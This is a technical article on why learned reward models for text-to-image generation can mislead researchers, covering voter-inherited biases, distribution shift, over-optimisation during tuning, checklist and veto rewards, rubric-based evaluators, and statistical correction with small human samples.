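A reward model can do well on its own test set and still mislead researchers. This can happen when the people who supplied its training votes share a taste that has little to do with quality, when the images it scores come from newer generators than its training images did, or when a developer has trained a generator to raise the same score that researchers use to judge it. It helps to know which problem an evaluator has, because retraining it on new votes can help it judge images from new generators but will not remove a taste that the new voters share.

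### Tastes inherited from the voters

HPSv2 gives high scores to bright, detailed, vivid images, probably because of the votes it was trained on. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rate winning and losing images from the votes used to train HPSv2 and PickScore.

| Winner's average lead over the loser | HPSv2's votes | PickScore's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.4 | 0.0 |
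| Composition | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Colour | 4.1 | −0.2 |

The team then used each reward model to tune BrushNet, a generator that fills in a marked region of an image. GPT-4 rated the colour of the results at 81 after tuning with HPSv2 and 71 after tuning with PickScore. Yuan and colleagues conclude that PickScore favours dim, simple, muted images. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that PickScore lacks HPSv2's preferences, because PickScore's vote data shows almost no preference either way.

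A reward model's bias toward vivid images harms some generators more than others. BrushNet's images were already vivid, and tuning with HPSv2 made them too vivid. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer images, and GPT-4 scored it higher overall after tuning with HPSv2 than with any other reward model.

Reward models also favour attractive faces, as human voters do. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes, such as hair colour and face shape, one at a time in 100 portraits. For four of five reward models, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). Attractiveness was not among the five strongest attributes for CLIP, the network PickScore and HPSv2.1 are built on, so the preference votes probably introduced the bias.

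ImageReward had the weakest correlation of the five, at 0.30. Its labellers ranked images by text alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, whereas labellers for other datasets gave their personal or aesthetic preferences. But rewording the question may make little difference. In the team's simulated contest, the more attractive generated faces led by 131 points when people judged aesthetics and by 117 when they judged fidelity.

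The team also tried correcting the scores afterwards by subtracting an amount that depends on how attractive the face is. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The lower correlation doesn't show that the corrected scores predict votes on image quality any better.

Tests on artificial images can be misleading about an evaluator's biases. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened and darkened the skin in portraits and scored the results with a widely used aesthetic predictor. On generated portraits, darker skin raised the score. On real photographs, the difference between the darker and lighter versions was reversed and less than a sixth as large, and the main effect was a lower score for altering the photograph in either direction. Mannering and colleagues also used edited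 portraits, so their results may be misleading in the same way. For HPSv3, at least, editing does not fully explain the bias, because its scores also had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two sets of unedited photographs.

### Images from newer generators

*Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* argues that metrics trained on votes about older generators may not work for newer ones, and may even favour the older models' style. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data an evaluator learned from and the data it judges.

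*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) lists results for other evaluators on both HPSv3's own test data and the newer benchmark by Hu and colleagues. These results make it unlikely that HPSv3's accuracy is low on the newer benchmark simply because that benchmark is harder.

| Evaluator | HPSv3's test data | Newer benchmark | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 60.2% | −16.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 66.0% | 59.8% | −6.2 |
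| GPT-5 | 72.4% | 70.5% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 75.1% | −1.5 |

If the newer pairs were much harder in general, GPT-5 and Gemini should have lost more than two points. Most of HPSv3's drop therefore reflects the loss of the advantage it had on its own benchmark. The newer benchmark has different prompts, labellers and generators, so we can't tell from these figures how much each change contributed. New generators can be a problem even for evaluators without preference training, as VQAScore's decline showed.

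### Training a generator on the score

Over-optimisation, which *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) calls reward hacking, can turn a small flaw in an evaluator into a large one.

Selecting images by a reward model's score also selects for the model's errors. Suppose each score is the image's true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally. If the highest-scoring of 100 images is chosen, on average only half of its lead comes from quality, and the other half comes from error. Training on the score goes further because it changes what the generator produces. The new images can become so unlike the ones people voted on that the reward model's errors grow faster than quality improves. The score then keeps rising while quality falls.

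The BrushNet experiments by Yuan and colleagues show why the training reward is a poor evaluator. In the table, rows are versions of BrushNet and columns are evaluators.

| Reward used for tuning | HPSv2 | PickScore | HPSv3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.51 | 22.13 | 5.75 | 79.4 |
| HPSv2 | 27.82 | 22.14 | 5.98 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 22.25 | 5.75 | 82.7 |
| Average rank across nine evaluators | 27.80 | 22.23 | 6.07 | 82.2 |

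HPSv2 and PickScore each gave their highest score to the version tuned on that metric. HPSv2 scored the PickScore version below the original, although GPT-4 rated the PickScore version best. HPSv3 also scored the HPSv2 version above the PickScore one, so it did not correct for HPSv2's bias. When the team used HPSv2 to select from more candidate images, scores from the public reward models kept improving while GPT-4's ratings eventually fell. GPT-4 is a VLM judge that may have its own biases, so these results are weaker evidence than human votes would be.

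Combining several evaluators helped here, but Yuan and colleagues later found that their combination could still be over-optimised. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* also found that combining rewards solved only part of the problem. Training with different reward models tended to produce images with visible artefacts. Adding a small reward model trained to penalise artefacts made the images more realistic.

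Over-optimisation can also produce images that contradict the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The average attractiveness predicted by a separate network rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 is supposed to measure how well an image fits its prompt, yet its score rose as the faces matched the prompt less.

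### Training FLUX.2-dev on 5 million votes

Ban and colleagues, who used far more votes, also encountered over-optimisation, and they had people evaluate the final result. Their reward model, based on the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B, learned from about 5 million Arena votes. During its training, the team slightly altered each image's colours and added faint noise so that the score would depend less on these surface features.

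They then used this reward to tune FLUX.2-dev on 10,000 prompts from Arena users. At each step, the generator made 24 images for each of 48 prompts, and training made the higher-scoring images more likely. The reward kept rising, but quality soon levelled off and then fell.

VLM judges measured quality by comparing each tuned version with the original on 1,000 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. A version tuned on the preference reward alone won 50.7% of the comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 41.7% of those judged by GPT-5.4. These win rates are flattering, because the team reported the best of five versions saved during training. The tuned images still looked good, but they increasingly left out things specified in the prompt. A single overall score allows this because better looks can outweigh a missing object.

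The team therefore added two checklists of yes-or-no questions, which a VLM answers for each image. The faithfulness checklist, with about 18 questions per prompt, covers the requested content. The constraint checklist covers unwanted additions, but applies only when the prompt leaves little room for invention, so an extra figure in an image of "a country road in an Impressionist style" is not penalized. The program rescales each reward to the same average and spread before adding them, so that none dominates.

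| Rewards used for tuning | Wins against original, Gemini | Wins against original, GPT-5.4 | Arena score, from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.2-dev) | – | – | 1133 |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | – |
| Faithfulness checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% | – |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% | – |
| Preference and both checklists | 64.2% | 56.1% | 1190 |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% | – |
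| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% | 1202 |

The faithfulness checklist did badly on its own, producing images with washed-out detail. The preference reward and the checklists evidently correct each other's faults.

Two faults remained after Ban and colleagues added the checklists. In an audit of 205 failures, they repeatedly found garbled or unrequested text, such as random letters on a napkin, and a drift to photorealism when the prompt asked for a drawn style. They built one detector that checks a single image for garbled text and another that compares the image with the original model's version to see which looks more like a photograph.

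The detectors work as vetoes on the preference reward. If *z* is the rescaled preference reward, and *v* is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

$$\bar{z} = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

An image with a reward of 1.5 and garbled text drops to 0, while one with a reward of −0.4 stays at −0.4. Avoiding the fault adds no reward, so the generator can't gain reward just by passing the detector. When the team instead added a bonus for passing the detectors, the win rate under Gemini was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto.

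The vetoes barely changed the overall win rate, but they changed which comparisons the model won. The version with vetoes won more often because of clean text and faithfulness, while the version without them won more often because of composition. Averaging the two networks' weights gave the best result under both judges.

Only the Arena scores for these models come from human votes. The final model's 69-point lead corresponds to a 60% win rate, so Gemini's estimate of 66% was probably too high and GPT-5.4's 57% too low, although the prompts and opponents differed. Gemini's estimate may also be inflated because the team used Gemini to choose which saved version to report. The same approach, without vetoes, raised the Arena score of another generator, Ideogram-4, from 1204 to 1224.

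The human votes confirm that the whole recipe works, but they are weaker evidence for its individual parts. Nobody on Arena voted on a version tuned with the preference reward alone, and the 12-point gap between the version without vetoes and the final one is within the margin of error. The evidence that the last two steps help therefore comes from the VLM judges.

The win rate also rose with the amount of vote data. With both checklists in place, it was 53.7% for a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs, 60.7% for 100,000, 61.1% for 500,000 and 64.2% for 5.6 million. Most of the gain came from the increase from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs. These figures come from Gemini and from one training run per size, and each has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

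Ban and colleagues also ran the full recipe with PickScore in place of their own reward model. The win rate fell from 66.0% to 62.6% with Gemini as judge but rose from 57.2% to 62.3% with GPT-5.4 as judge. They report no human comparison of the two versions, so it is unclear whether people would notice a benefit from the extra votes.

### Evaluators with readable rules

Kao and colleagues' AutoRubric-T2I learns weighted rules from 256 human choices, offering an alternative to a single opaque preference score. The table shows each judge's accuracy on the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, using whichever of two learned rule sets was more accurate for that judge.

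| VLM judge | Compares two images directly | Scores each image, no rules | Scores each image, learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 56.9% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 62.1% | 71.4% |

(The middle column counts a tied score as half right.)

The rules are most useful when the evaluator scores images one at a time, as it does in training. For the strongest judge, the gain is less than a point over asking the same judge to choose between two images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* found larger gains for strong judges with a different method. The method has a VLM write a rubric explaining each human choice, discards rubrics that don't lead a judge to the same choice, and merges the rest. GPT-5's accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 70.5% to 74.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 75.1% to 78.9%.

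Learned rules also seem harder for a generator to exploit in training. When Kao and colleagues prompted a generator tuned on HPSv3 for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, it added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the image a high score. On UniGenBench++, which tests how well images follow short prompts, tuning with HPSv3 lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 61.0 to 58.8, while tuning with the learned rules raised it to 62.7.

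The results of a small human test were consistent with this. Thirty graduate students chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They chose the rule-tuned model's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The published 95% interval, 41% to 49%, treats all 600 choices as independent, so it is too narrow for a claim about new prompts.

Readable rules make an evaluator's taste visible but do not remove it. In one set learned from HPSv3's votes, the rule with the largest weight (1.52) favors realistic and sophisticated lighting. Another, with a weight of 0.76, favors atmosphere over correct text or object counts when an image is much more beautiful. A rule against omitting objects for a prettier scene has a weight of only 0.02, though a similar rule about missing objects has a weight of 0.50. A developer who disagrees with these priorities can change the weights.

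The weights still depend on the votes used to fit them. Kao and colleagues warn that the weights may not suit unusual material, such as images dominated by text, and suggest refitting them on a small sample of that material. Scoring is also slow because the judge must answer 20 questions about every image, so a training run with 40,000 images needs 800,000 answers. On HPSv3's own test data, the rules reached 70.0% with Gemini 3 Flash, below the 74.0% that the team measured for HPSv3.

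### Correcting automatic results with a small human sample

Researchers can measure an existing evaluator's error and subtract it, rather than build a better evaluator. Prediction-powered inference does this by combining many automatic results with a few human votes.

Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B on *N* pairs of images, and labellers vote on a separate random sample of *n* pairs that the evaluator has also judged. Let *f* be 1 when the evaluator picks A and 0 when it picks B, and let *Y* record the labeller's choice in the same way, with 0.5 for a tie. The corrected win rate is

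$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the automatic result on the large sample, and the second is the average gap between human judgments and the evaluator's. If both samples come from the same kinds of prompts, any bias in *f* appears in both terms and cancels on average.

In an invented example, a reward model picks A in 64% of 5,000 pairs. On another 300 pairs with human votes, it picks A in 65% and people pick A in 57%. The reward model is therefore 8 points too generous to A, and the corrected estimate is

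$$64\% + (57\% - 65\%) = 56\%$$

The variance also has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y - f)}{n}$$

With 5,000 pairs, the first part is tiny. The second depends on how often the reward model and the labellers disagree on individual pairs. Suppose they disagree on 60 of the 300. The reward model must then have wrongly picked A 42 times and wrongly picked B 18 times, to give the difference of 24 pairs between 65% and 57%. The variance of *Y* − *f* is 0.20 − 0.08² ≈ 0.194, so

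$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{0.230}{5000} + \frac{0.194}{300} \approx 0.00069$$

The corrected estimate is 56%, with a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval of ± 5.2 points. The uncorrected result, 64% ± 1.3 points, looks much more precise, but its interval excludes the corrected estimate.

### When the correction saves human votes

The 300 human votes alone give an unbiased estimate of 57% ± 5.6 points. Adding the reward model's 5,000 automatic results narrowed the margin of error by less than half a point. The benefit depends on how often the reward model agrees with individual votes.

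| Agreement on single pairs | Margin after correction | Equivalent number of human votes | Equivalent with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | ±6.3 points | 240 | 350 |
| 80% | ±5.2 points | 350 | 450 |
| 90% | ±3.7 points | 680 | 760 |

At 70% agreement, the correction makes the estimate less precise than one based on the 300 votes alone. In this example, it helps only when agreement is above 76%. On the difficult pairs that Hu and colleagues selected, HPSv3 (60%) and Gemini 3 Pro (74%) would both fall short.

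The last column uses a refined version that gives less weight to an unreliable evaluator:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_n$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the averages over the pairs with votes, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the average over the others. A weight of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the evaluator. With the best weight, the variance is

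$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the human votes and the evaluator's picks. Apart from a small error in estimating the weight, this version is never less precise than the votes alone.

By the same formula, when two models are about equally good, an evaluator that agrees with people on a share *a* of pairs can save at most (2*a* − 1)² of the human votes, even with unlimited automatic results. This is 4% at 60% agreement, 16% at 70%, 36% at 80% and 64% at 90%. Disagreement among people limits how often an evaluator can agree with them, so it also limits the saving. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, the saving is at most 16%.

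The method therefore saves the most human votes when people mostly agree, the evaluator predicts their choices well, and automatic results are easy to produce in large numbers. It saves few votes in close contests between good models, where tastes differ and choices are hard to predict.

The correction also fails if the labelled pairs are not a random sample of the pairs being evaluated. Votes on portraits cannot correct results on posters, and the error measured for models A and B may not apply to C. If the developer retrains A, the team needs new votes because the old ones were cast on images from the earlier version.

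### Rules for using a learned evaluator

The final result should never come from the reward used for training or from a closely related reward model. A different kind of judge is safer, and two are better, because a disagreement like the 9-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 on the preference-only model is a reason to collect human votes. The final test should also use new prompts. Ban and colleagues' final model had a win rate of 66% on the prompts used to select it, but 60% on 791 outside prompts. They suggest the rate fell because the outside prompts were simpler, but selection may also have inflated the 66% figure.

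Researchers should check how often an evaluator agrees with people on the models they are comparing now. With 300 votes, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious decline. They should also count how many of the errors favour each model. In the example above, the reward model wrongly favoured A 42 times and B 18 times, an imbalance that would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred studies.

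Votes need renewing whenever a new type of generator appears or tuning changes a model's style. The growing share of "both are bad" votes on Arena's chatbots showed that people's standards change too. With a small budget, a few hundred votes on current models are more useful than a larger set on older ones, because only votes on current models can show the evaluator's present error.
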